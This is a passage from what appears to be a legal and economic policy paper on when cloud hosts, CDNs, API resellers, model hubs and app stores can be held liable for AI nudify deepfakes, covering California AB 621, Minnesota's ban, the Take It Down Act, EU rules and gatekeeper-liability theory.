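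Finding the right supplier may be harder, because a CDN can hide where a site is hosted. A victim may also not know which site made her picture. Chiu called this "almost impossible to determine" in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. The notice rule partly avoids the problem, since the sender must show that the service breaks the law but, as the rule is written, need not show that it made a picture of her. To collect damages, though, she must show that a violation harmed her, which will usually mean connecting her picture to the site.

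A victim who wins can recover the defendant's gains from the deepfake and either her actual losses or statutory damages. Statutory damages range from $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She can also seek punitive damages, attorney's fees and a court order. She has three years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the violation.

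Prosecutors can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if it was malicious, and don't have to prove that anyone suffered actual harm. This makes them the more likely plaintiffs against a supplier. The statute doesn't specify whether a host that ignores a complaint for a year commits one violation or many.

TechNet, a technology industry group, won amendments to AB 621 confirming that it covers only ongoing services and clarifying what counts as notice. It still opposed the bill because people could sue any supplier that fails to act within 30 days. The concern has some basis, since AB 621 has neither the DMCA's statement under penalty of perjury nor its counter-notice. A cautious host might drop a lawful adult site whose performers had all consented, because investigating a complaint could cost more than the customer is worth.

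### How Section 230 could empty the rule

Under California law, a cloud host can now be presumed to have knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided abuse if it keeps serving a nudify site after a victim reports it. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself with the site's watermark and sends the host screenshots of the site, along with the required information. The presumption applies if the host opens the site, does nothing, and is still renting processors to the operator on day 31.

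The host cannot rely on the exemption for internet service providers. That exemption covers companies that only transmit, route or provide access to other people's content. Its definition comes from California's net neutrality law, which concerns sellers of broadband access. A CDN probably cannot rely on the exemption either.

The more serious obstacle is that the law "does not apply to conduct that is protected by federal law", including Section 230. If a court follows *Zeran* and the GoDaddy cases, the host will win even though it read her complaint. The 30-day rule would then add almost nothing against an ordinary web host. California could not have solved this by deleting this exception, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws.

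The rule is more promising against suppliers that do something other than publish. The woman could again argue that the host in example A helps to make the images. A nudify operator that sells a white-label API to other sites is in an even weaker position because its own model creates the unlawful part of each picture. A developer that knowingly kept selling API access to a nudify site would have a similar problem. Two plaintiffs' lawyers writing in the Daily Journal (2026) expect AB 621 to reach intermediaries that "turn a blind eye to exploitative networks". That seems right for these suppliers but optimistic for hosts that only store and deliver a site.

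The model hub in example A has a different defense. It is probably not enabling the site's *ongoing* operation, because the operator has already downloaded the model and the site would keep working if the hub deleted the model's page. The supplier presumption doesn't help the victim in example B, because the primary purpose of a companion chatbot or writing aid is not to make sexual deepfakes.

### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

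The first prominent attempt to use the law against suppliers targeted app stores. In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google's. "Generating nonconsensual intimate images is illegal, harmful and completely unacceptable," he said, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, connects the letters to AB 621. In them, Chiu used the law's language to accuse the companies of "knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding" the sale of the images.

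Chiu gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, he also wanted them to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps. Google said it had removed all five of its apps. Apple said it had removed three, and it told four other developers to fix violations or face removal.

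The payment demand may be the most important part legally. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) interprets it as a way around Section 230, since taking a share of a sale is different from publishing an app. A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in September 2025, when he let users sue Apple, Google and Meta for processing payments in casino-style apps. If the argument succeeds under AB 621, it will also help against card networks and payment processors, but not against a cloud host whose customer pays a normal bill for servers.

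Chiu would also have to deal with the words "primary purpose", because the 13 apps mostly advertised themselves as face-swapping tools. A Cornell and Georgetown study described by TechSpot found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores. Of the 155 tested, 70% let users put a face on a nude image without any technical safeguard. None openly advertised itself as a nudification app. If a court decided that such an app's primary purpose was harmless entertainment, the presumption against suppliers would not apply, and the city would have to prove that Apple or Google acted knowingly or recklessly.

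Earlier warnings would help it do so. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, wrote to both companies about nudify apps in January and April 2026. Because the letters came from neither a victim nor a prosecutor, they could not start the 30-day period, but they are evidence of what the companies knew. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) announced earlier letters in which 47 attorneys general asked search and payment companies what they were doing about sexual deepfakes.

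In October Apple changed its guidelines to ban nudify apps disguised as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, calls this change the minimum and notes that Apple's rules had already prohibited such apps. Sherman works for the campaign group UltraViolet Action, which in December was still urging attorneys general to sue the app stores. No court appears to have ruled on a supplier's liability under AB 621, so the clearest effect so far is that two large companies removed some apps after receiving a letter.

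### Minnesota's ban on the tool

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which has no notice period, took effect on August 1, 2026, but is now on hold. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, software or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it. Nudifying means realistically showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. The law also bans advertising such a service.

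The person depicted can claim up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The prohibition doesn't require proof that the company knew what the user was doing or that anyone had complained.

The law exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. This protects conventional photo editors, but its effect on open-weight models is less clear. Installing one can be difficult, but the definition concerns only skill in controlling the output, and once the model is installed, producing a fake nude may take only a short prompt.

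The law plainly covers the operator in example A and a developer such as xAI that runs its own image generator. Read literally, it might also cover the cloud host, because the host's customer uses its service to make the images. But a court might decide that the ban applies only to the service the end user sees. Minnesota, like California, left Section 230's protections intact, so a host could also invoke them.

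xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually have to pass "strict scrutiny", meaning that they must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) thinks Minnesota's law will fail this test because it has no exception for consent. It could apply to an adult who edits a photograph of herself.

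Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) compares Minnesota's nudification law with an earlier state statute against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow and had exceptions for less harmful cases. The article also reports that the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, supported an early version of the nudification bill but turned against it because the group thought the final text failed to balance free speech with remedies for victims.

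The courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it in July and again in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it and had not shown irreparable harm. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he also found "without hesitation" in September that the balance of interests favored the state.

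On October 2, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so there is little indication of which parts of the law concern the judges.

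AB 621 may be easier to defend. It applies where the person depicted did not consent or was a minor, and it has exceptions for newsworthy material and matters of public concern. Its presumption about suppliers depends on evidence of unlawful conduct, while Minnesota's law restricts a tool before anyone has misused it. But a supplier could still argue that California's rule pushes companies to cut off lawful speech to avoid a lawsuit.

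### Removing the image within 48 hours

The federal Take It Down Act deals with the image after someone has posted it. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms had one year to set up a removal process. A platform must remove an intimate image, whether a real photograph or a deepfake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must be signed, identify the image, explain that the sender did not consent, and give contact details.

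The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Victims cannot use the act to sue a platform that ignores their requests. The act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child.

The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for content from their users, or that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. It excludes broadband providers and email. The duty clearly covers X, but it normally doesn't cover a cloud host or an API reseller, because neither provides a public forum. It might cover the nudify site in example A, because supplying such images is the site's business. But the site's anonymous operator could ignore a removal request, and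 the act does not transfer the duty to the host if that happens.

California legislators have considered a similar duty for pornographic websites. AB 1705, introduced in February 2026, would require those sites to remove nonconsensual material within 48 hours and would treat each further day as a separate violation. It excludes cloud storage "based on that function alone", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Pornographic internet websites* (2026). Either kind of removal rule can limit how far an image spreads, but it doesn't stop an AI generator from making more.

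### The European Union's ban and its product liability rules

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The act's prohibitions apply to companies that place a system on the market, put it into service or use it. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

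The ban covers the operator in example A if the site serves people in the EU, and releasing a system as open source doesn't exempt it. A company that only rents out processors doesn't obviously do any of the three prohibited things. A victim who wants the host to act would do better to send it a notice under the Digital Services Act. The ban strengthens such a notice because the host can hardly claim it needed a detailed legal examination to recognize an illegal service.

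The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people compensation for defective products whether or not anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, and a component can be software or a digital service that the product needs to work.

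These definitions could cover a closed model inside somebody else's app, as in example B. If the model was unsafe and made the app unsafe, the victim could claim from the model's developer as well as from the app's maker. A cloud host faces less risk even if its servers count as a component, because a server that worked as it should was not defective.

If the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, the directive lets her ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month. An API reseller might count as a distributor, and would then have good reason to know whose model it is selling. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if consumers can buy from traders there and the site makes the product look like its own or like that of a trader it controls. Most downloads from model hubs would not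 meet these conditions.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model to a hub is usually exempt, while a company that builds the model into a paid app can be liable for defects in the model. A company that releases open weights as part of its business may not qualify for the exemption. Someone who substantially modifies a model, for example by removing its safeguards, can become its manufacturer.

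The directive will still be of limited use to the victim of a fake nude. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover humiliation or loss of privacy alone, or money lost to fraud. The victim would also have to show that the system was defective, and that word does not naturally describe a nudify site that worked as its operator intended. It better describes a general image model with weak safeguards. The developer of such a model could not reduce its liability to the victim merely because a third party's misuse had contributed to the harm.

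### Proposals to protect developers

American proposals to limit developers' liability would make the third party's role much more important. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override some state AI laws, including by barring states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It argued that AI development crosses state lines and affects national security, and that conflicting state rules would hold it back. The proposal would have left states free to enforce general laws that protect children and prevent fraud.

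If Congress adopted that rule, xAI could cite it against Minnesota's law, whose penalty depends on what a user does with the tool. The state would answer that it is punishing the company's own decision to offer the tool. The effect on cloud hosts and app stores is harder to predict because they are not ordinarily the model's developer. A rule that protected only developers might even encourage victims to sue these companies.

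Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect the developer of an advanced model from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published its safety plans and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, saying this approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. But publishing a plan costs a large laboratory little compared with the losses the bill covers, and a victim could not sue over a plan that was merely careless.

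Texas gives AI companies limited protection when others misuse their systems. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. The law does not hold a company liable for another person's prohibited use of its system. The maker of a purpose-built nudify tool can therefore be liable, but the maker of a general model that someone misuses is protected. The protection does not cover ordinary negligence claims.

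The table compares the laws that impose duties. AB 621 is the only one with a deadline for cutting off a customer.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Sanction | Providers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 621 | Evidence from a person depicted or a prosecutor that the provider serves a deepfake pornography service | Stop supplying the service | 30 days, unless a court extends it | Damages of up to $50,000 per work, or $250,000 with malice. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 or $50,000 per violation. | Any supplier that enables the service to keep operating, except internet access providers and conduct that Section 230 protects |
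| Minnesota's nudification law (on hold) | Letting a user nudify a picture, or doing it for them | Do not offer or advertise the tool | None | Up to three times actual damages, punitive damages, and penalties of up to $500,000 per use | Operators and developers that run the tool. Hosts and hubs are uncertain. |
| Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person depicted | Remove the image and known identical copies | 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission penalties | Public platforms for user content, and sites that regularly publish such images |
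| EU AI Act ban | Placing a prohibited system on the market, putting it into service or using it | Do not do so | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Developers and operators. Companies that only rent out processors are probably outside it. |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes a covered injury or loss | Compensate the victim | One month for a distributor to name a responsible company or its own supplier | Compensation, with no fine | Makers of software and components, importers, and some distributors and marketplaces |

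## What can each provider see, and what can it stop?

California's 30-day rule depends on suppliers being able to check a complaint about a nudify site and then cut the site off. A cloud host can usually do both, but other suppliers often can't. A supplier that can't tell harmful use from lawful use must either turn away whole groups of customers or accept the risk of liability.

### Cloud hosts and content delivery networks

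Heim and colleagues read privacy policies and spoke to large and small providers to find out what cloud hosts record. Hosts normally keep the customer's name, billing address, card details and IP addresses. They log which processors the customer rented and for how long, so they can bill for them. They also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their data centers running. They do not normally inspect the customer's code or data, which on a nudify site would include the uploaded photographs and the finished images.

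A host measures its customers' processor use itself, so they can hardly falsify it, though they can lie about their names. To assess how much a host could infer from these measurements, Heim and colleagues cite research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that real data centers are more varied, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if the host has to report its suspicions to a regulator.

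This kind of inference would not help much in example A. It might show that the customer is running an image generator, but the processors do much the same work whether or not the picture shows a nude. Heim and colleagues also focus mainly on developers that rent tens of thousands of chips, and their proposals would not cover the vast majority of customers.

The host could learn more by looking inside the customer's machines, but hosts promise not to do this without permission unless the law compels them or they need to keep the system working. Customers with trade secrets or medical records would probably not accept a weaker promise. Some newer processors offer "confidential computing", which hides a customer's code and data even from the host. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will use it to prove one fact about their work, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything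 else. But the operator of a nudify site has no reason to volunteer such a proof, and confidential computing would prevent the host from inspecting the site's code and data.

But the host in example A can open the site in a browser like anyone else, so it doesn't need to look inside the machine. This makes a public service much easier to police than a private one. If a gang rents processors to run its own chatbot for writing fraudulent letters, there is no site to visit, and the host may suspect nothing until the police contact it.

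A cloud host can easily close a customer's account. It can also suspend the customer while it investigates, or reduce the computing power available. According to Heim and colleagues, it can't currently block one model and leave the customer's other work alone unless it looks at the code or data. This limit hardly matters for a nudify site, where the whole business is the problem, but it matters a great deal if the customer runs an app with thousands of honest users and a few dishonest ones.

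A content delivery network (CDN) has its customer's account details, and it normally handles a site's pages in readable form so that it can copy them. It can stop serving the site, but the site remains on the operator's server, where visitors may still be able to reach it. If the CDN deletes its copies but continues to serve the site, it will fetch new ones.

The address of the server a CDN hides may be the most useful thing it has, since a victim can use it to identify which host to complain to. Pressure on infrastructure companies can also make a site harder to reach. Gorwa and Veale can imagine this happening to model hubs that refuse to moderate, as it did to the harassment forum Kiwi Farms.

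### Firms that run the model

A firm that runs a model behind an API can see far more, because every prompt passes through its computers. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists what the firm could log for each request, including the time, the sender's internet address, the text or picture submitted and the model's answer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for their image-analysis services by use, so they were already counting requests.

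Javadi and colleagues suggest two ways to search these records for misuse. If the firm knows what the danger is, it can look for specific signs. For example, a customer who submits many pictures of crowds to a facial recognition service may be carrying out mass surveillance. If the firm doesn't know what to look for, it can flag customers whose use suddenly changes or differs from that of similar customers. Both methods only identify customers who deserve a closer look.

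Even when a firm reads a prompt, it may not learn what the user intends. A request for a polite letter asking a customer to pay into a new bank account could come from a fraudster or an accounts department. A request to undress a woman in an uploaded photograph is clearer, and the firm mainly needs to establish whether she consented. Monitoring is therefore likely to work better against sexual deepfakes than against fraud.

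The firm also has a wider choice of responses than a cloud host. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several, including blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, filtering the model's output, removing features, prohibiting certain uses and withdrawing the model altogether. These responses can be combined. In one hypothetical case, people use a model to destabilize a small country's government, and the developer limits hourly prompts for everyone except customers it has already approved for critical work such as emergency services.

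The developer in this story had access to all the prompts but learned of the campaign from journalists. That seems realistic, because a large developer receives too many prompts for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues list data overload and false alarms among the difficulties of monitoring. They also note that their methods are largely unenforceable once a developer has released a model openly.

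Another firm may still run that open model as a service, and would then have the control the developer gave up. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that the major hubs prohibit or restrict. Two commercial API firms offered 3,930 of these models. The study bases its definition of harm on the hubs' rules, so many of the models probably make lawful pornography. But a firm can check a model's description before adding the model to its catalog, without monitoring customers.

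Confidentiality limits monitoring here too. Business customers may not want a supplier to study their prompts. European data protection law is another obstacle, because pictures and text can reveal sensitive facts such as a person's health. Javadi and colleagues think the supplier would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned before examining such data, but it can't identify them without examining the data first. They suggest that a law requiring monitoring could solve this by giving suppliers a legal basis for it.

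Old misuse is harder to investigate because firms eventually delete some records. Storage costs money, and many customers prefer a supplier that deletes their prompts quickly. A woman who discovers a fake nude of herself a year after someone made it may find that the firm has deleted the prompt, the picture and the internet address. Records also help only if the firm hands them over when investigators ask, which xAI allegedly failed to do in Jane Doe 4's case.

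### API resellers

In example B, the developer can read a threatening prompt but may see only the reseller's account. It can refuse the prompt if its filters recognize the threat. But to stop the person from trying again, it may have to suspend the reseller, which could cut off millions of people if the reseller is as large as OpenRouter. A developer will rarely do that over one threat. The reseller is better placed because it can close the app's account, and the app is better placed still because it can ban the user.

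A reseller normally handles prompts in readable form, so it could run its own filters. A simpler improvement would be to attach to each request a code that identifies the customer without naming them. The developer could then block one customer and tell the reseller which one, without the reseller having to share its customer list. If the app did the same for its users, the developer could block a single person.

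This depends on the companies in the middle being honest. Sellers of shadow APIs hide where their access comes from and are unlikely to label their customers accurately. A banned user can also open a new account, so the codes would be of limited use at a reseller that doesn't know who its customers are.

### Model hubs

A hub can see a model's files, its description, the uploader's account and usually a download count, but not what people do with the model on their own computers. Gorwa and Veale therefore distinguish three ways a hub might judge a model: by what the uploader intended, by how people have actually misused it, or by how they are likely to misuse it. They compare these to intent-based, knowledge-based and strict liability, respectively.

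Intent is the easiest to judge because uploaders often state it. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and the company considers how a project is configured and marketed. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. Since 2023 its policy has also taken account of how people have used a model. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before sharing a model that could produce child abuse material.

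Some violations are obvious. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face that have explicit file names and are designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. A model that just reproduces someone's face is harder to judge because, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out, it makes sexual images only if users choose to make them.

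Other uploads have no useful description. Wang and colleagues examined 942 collections of files on Hugging Face that an outside archive used to store image models, and about 80% had a blank description or none. The hub still has the files and already has them scanned for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. But a model's purpose is much harder to detect from its files than a virus is, and the hub might have to run the model to find out what it does.

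Software can help hubs identify harmful models that come with descriptions. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort nearly 29,000 image models by advertised purpose and had two experts check a sample of 500. About one in eight of the models labeled harmful was mislabeled. That is accurate enough to select models for human review, but a hub that deleted every flagged model would remove many harmless ones.

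Past removals suggest that hubs often fail to act even when they could. In 2019, GitHub disabled copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes of women, after users reported them, but Gorwa and Veale found that several copies still appeared to be online in 2023. Hugging Face was slower in a later case. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people re-uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people there, and some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. People had already told Hugging Face about those models, so it didn't need a new way to detect them.

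Hubs also remove things they perhaps should have kept. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, saying that the license of the underlying software prohibited "political activities". GitHub had apparently refused a similar request from China to remove such models worldwide. When the record industry demanded that GitHub remove a program for downloading YouTube videos, GitHub did so, then restored it after taking legal advice. It also created a $1 million fund to help developers fight such demands. Few smaller hubs could afford to do the same, so a threat of liability would probably make them delete more lawful material.

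Even a quick removal can come too late. In 2024 Microsoft published the language model WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face, then quickly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared it, according to *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft also couldn't withdraw the license. The paper proposes licenses that would let a developer order people to stop using a model. Responsible companies might obey, but the operator in example A probably wouldn't.

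Users also prepare for removals. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading all the celebrity models he had saved. The company later introduced a storage feature that it advertised as preserving access to models deleted from the site. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that were no longer on Civitai but still available through the outside archive. They recommend that hubs share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, to help each other recognize those files.

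Less drastic measures include disabling a model's online demo, requiring users to log in and asking for contact details before a download. These measures may discourage casual misuse, but hubs generally don't verify the contact details. Gorwa and Veale suggest such a requirement could amount to "friction theatre".

A hub has much more control when it also runs the models. Hugging Face lets users build small browser apps called Spaces, which run on its hardware. AI Forensics (2026), a research group, counted 1.5 million of them in July and found some that were built specifically to undress people in photographs. Seven of the nine image-editing tools it tested produced fake nudes and had no safeguards to bypass, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

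The researchers also found that almost three quarters of requests in the largest Spaces were sexual, according to MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026), though not all of those requests would have involved real people. If an outside group could measure this, Hugging Face presumably could too. It can also switch off a Space, which stops anyone from using it on Hugging Face.

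### The incentive not to look

A provider may prefer not to use the access it has. In 2020, when Javadi and colleagues were writing, EU law protected a host that played a passive role and did not know about illegal material. A host that monitored its customers could lose this protection, because it would be playing a more active role and might find something it then had to act on. Javadi and colleagues concluded that providers might prefer to "play dumb". They also doubted that the protection covered firms running their own models. If it did not, those firms would have less to lose by monitoring.

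The Digital Services Act partly solves this problem by protecting voluntary checks. But a hub whose software identifies a nudify model must still remove it quickly or risk liability, while a hub without such software can wait for a complaint before acting.

In the United States, Section 230 protects the providers it covers whether or not they knew about the abuse, so they have less incentive to avoid looking for it. The incentive is stronger where Section 230 doesn't apply and the victim relies on a claim of aiding and abetting. The victim's best evidence would be a record showing that the provider had recognized the abuse and carried on, and a provider that never looked has no such record. The doctrine of willful blindness helps the victim only if the provider already strongly suspected the abuse.

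Automated checks make it harder to decide what a company knows, as the dispute over Meta's advertising review in *Bouck* showed. If courts treat a company as knowing everything its filter has scanned, a firm that filters every prompt will face more legal risk than one that filters none. If they count only what employees have read, a company can automate all its moderation and truthfully say that nobody knew. A sensible compromise would be to count what the software flagged, especially if it flagged the same customer repeatedly.

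Negligence law gives providers a reason to look for harmful uses, because a court may ask what a careful company would have checked. A notice rule like California's also reduces the advantage of ignorance, but it gives providers no reason to search before somebody complains.

### Where a duty would help

The table compares what each provider normally sees, how precisely it can act and how much it can reverse. None can take back a picture or letter that a user has already saved.

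| Provider | What it normally sees | How precisely it can act | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Account, payment, processor use and traffic, plus any public website | Usually the whole account | It can stop the service, and restore it after a mistake. |
| CDN | Account, traffic, the pages it delivers and the address of the site's server | Usually the whole site | It can stop or restore delivery, but the site stays on its server. |
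| Firm that runs a model for its own customers | Prompts, uploads, outputs and customer accounts | One request, user or feature | It can withdraw or restore access at any time. |
| API reseller | Its customers' accounts and normally their prompts | One customer, such as an app | It can withdraw or restore a customer's access. |
| Developer behind a reseller | Prompts and outputs, but only the reseller's account | One request, or the entire reseller | It can withdraw or restore the reseller's access. |
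| Model hub offering downloads | Files, descriptions, uploader accounts and download counts | One model or one uploader | It can restore a deleted page but cannot recall copies. |

A duty to look for abuse makes the most sense for firms that run models, including hubs that host online apps, because they can check prompts and outputs and stop one user without cutting off the rest. A useful duty for resellers could be to keep their customers' traffic separate and to act when a developer reports one of those customers.

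A duty to respond to specific complaints seems more appropriate for cloud hosts and CDNs. It would work well against public sites set up for abuse, but it would do little about private misuse on rented machines, which the host can't see and outsiders can't report. Requiring hosts to search for that misuse would mean inspecting every lawful customer's work.

Hubs that offer downloads should also respond to complaints, but timing matters more for them. Reviewing models before publication could keep an openly abusive one from spreading, while removing it six months later mainly stops new users from finding it on the hub. Hubs could limit the cost by having people review only models that depict real people or advertise sexual uses.

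## Does it make sense to charge the provider when the user cannot be found?

Precautions such as reviewing uploads, answering complaints and keeping customers' traffic separate cost money, and some honest customers will lose their accounts by mistake. Providers have less reason to take these precautions if somebody else bears the harm. Economists have asked since the 1980s when the law should make another party pay because the wrongdoer can't. Their answers depend largely on what that party would do to reduce its liability.

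### Why suing the user deters so little

The threat of damages deters only people who have something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident that makes him liable for $100,000. He will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because a court can't collect more than he has. He will therefore do dangerous things too often and take too little care. He may also go without liability insurance, since 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses he would never have borne himself.

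The same reasoning applies to an anonymous user. Suppose he gains $500 by making fake nudes that cause $20,000 of harm. If he cares only about money and could pay the full $20,000, the prospect of a lawsuit deters him once his chance of having to pay exceeds 2.5%, because 2.5% of $20,000 is $500. If he owns only $2,000, the chance has to exceed 25%. Someone who gives a false name and pays in cryptocurrency may reasonably think his chance is well below 2.5%.

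Being hard to find and being unable to pay are different problems with different remedies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, because economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms. If wrongdoers are rich but only one in 100 pays, a court could in theory restore the deterrent by awarding 100 times the harm. A larger award would not deter the user who has only $2,000. Better tracing would deter him only if it raised his chance of paying to more than 25%.

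Prison can deter people who have no money, but Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, doubt that it is enough to deter computer crime. When the risk of arrest is small, the sentence would have to be very long to deter anyone, and juries are reluctant to punish nonviolent crimes so severely.

### When a gatekeeper should pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who won't approve false accounts, for example, can prevent a fraud without catching anyone. Kraakman thought this kind of liability made sense under four conditions:

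- The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties do not deter the people who commit it.
- Gatekeepers do not already have enough reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can stop it reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers have.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The nudify site in example A meets most of these conditions. Its operator is hard to sue, the cloud host earns money from it, and the host can check a complaint by opening the site. It is doubtful that the host can reliably stop the operator, who may rent from someone else. Private misuse on rented machines fits the conditions much less well, because the host can't see it.

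Lichtman and Posner applied similar reasoning to internet providers and computer viruses. People who write viruses are hard to trace and could never pay for damage that runs into billions of dollars. An internet provider can notice unusual traffic, keep records that help the police, and disconnect a computer that a hacker has taken over. Lichtman and Posner admit that they are not experts on the technology, but they see this as a reason for liability, because it would push the people who do understand the technology to find the best precautions.

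They would not hold a company liable just because it could help. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but the monitoring would invade people's privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. Searching private machines for fraud seems to raise the same problems, but closing a nudify site after a complaint doesn't.

Lichtman and Posner also want courts to be skeptical of companies that arrange their own lack of control. Their example is taxi businesses that put each cab in a separate company to limit what an injured person can collect. By their reasoning, an API reseller that sends every customer's prompts through one credential shouldn't escape liability by pointing out that the developer couldn't tell those customers apart.

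Charging a provider can be useful even if the provider can do nothing more to prevent harm. The charge raises the price of a risky service, so some customers move to a safer one. Lichtman and Posner give this argument less weight than prevention. A provider that pays for all the harm its customers do, but receives nothing for the benefits they bring to other people, may serve too few customers.

### What a formal model adds

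Raising prices often fails to drive away a cloud host's harmful customers when those customers can't be made to pay for the harm. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) shows why, using a model in which a platform charges firms for each interaction with a user. Some firms are safe and others are harmful, and the harmful ones earn more from each interaction.

If the law makes firms pay for enough of the harm they cause, harmful firms earn less than safe ones, so they leave first when the platform raises its price. If firms pay little or nothing for the harm, the harmful ones can afford a higher price, so the safe firms leave first. The platform can then reduce harm only by searching for harmful firms and blocking them, which Hua and Spier call auditing. In their model, a platform that faces no liability spends nothing on auditing.

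A nudify operator who can't be traced pays nothing for the harm, and may well earn more from a rented processor than a student or a small business does. The model therefore supports making the host liable. It also suggests that the host should sometimes pay less than the full harm that remains after the firm has paid its share. In the simplest case, the firm pays nothing, harmful firms always cause harm and safe firms never do. The best amount for the platform to pay is then:

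*harm − (harmful firm's benefit − safe firm's benefit)*

If the harm is $20,000 and a harmful firm gains $500 more than a safe one, the platform should pay $19,500. Hua and Spier subtract the $500 because they count the harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society. The platform ignores that profit when it blocks the firm, so full liability would lead it to spend too much on auditing. Few people would want to count a nudify site's profits as a benefit, and if those profits don't count, there is no reason to subtract them.

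In the main version of the model, auditing never blocks a safe firm by mistake. This simplification matters more for AI than the previous one, and it leaves out the harm that most worries critics of provider liability.

The argument for liability also depends on who suffers the harm. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary, and may even do damage, if the people at risk are customers who can see how carefully the platform checks its sellers and who take all the harm into account. Such customers would pay less to shop on a careless platform. The woman in the fake nude never chose the cloud host, so the host loses no business from her by being careless.

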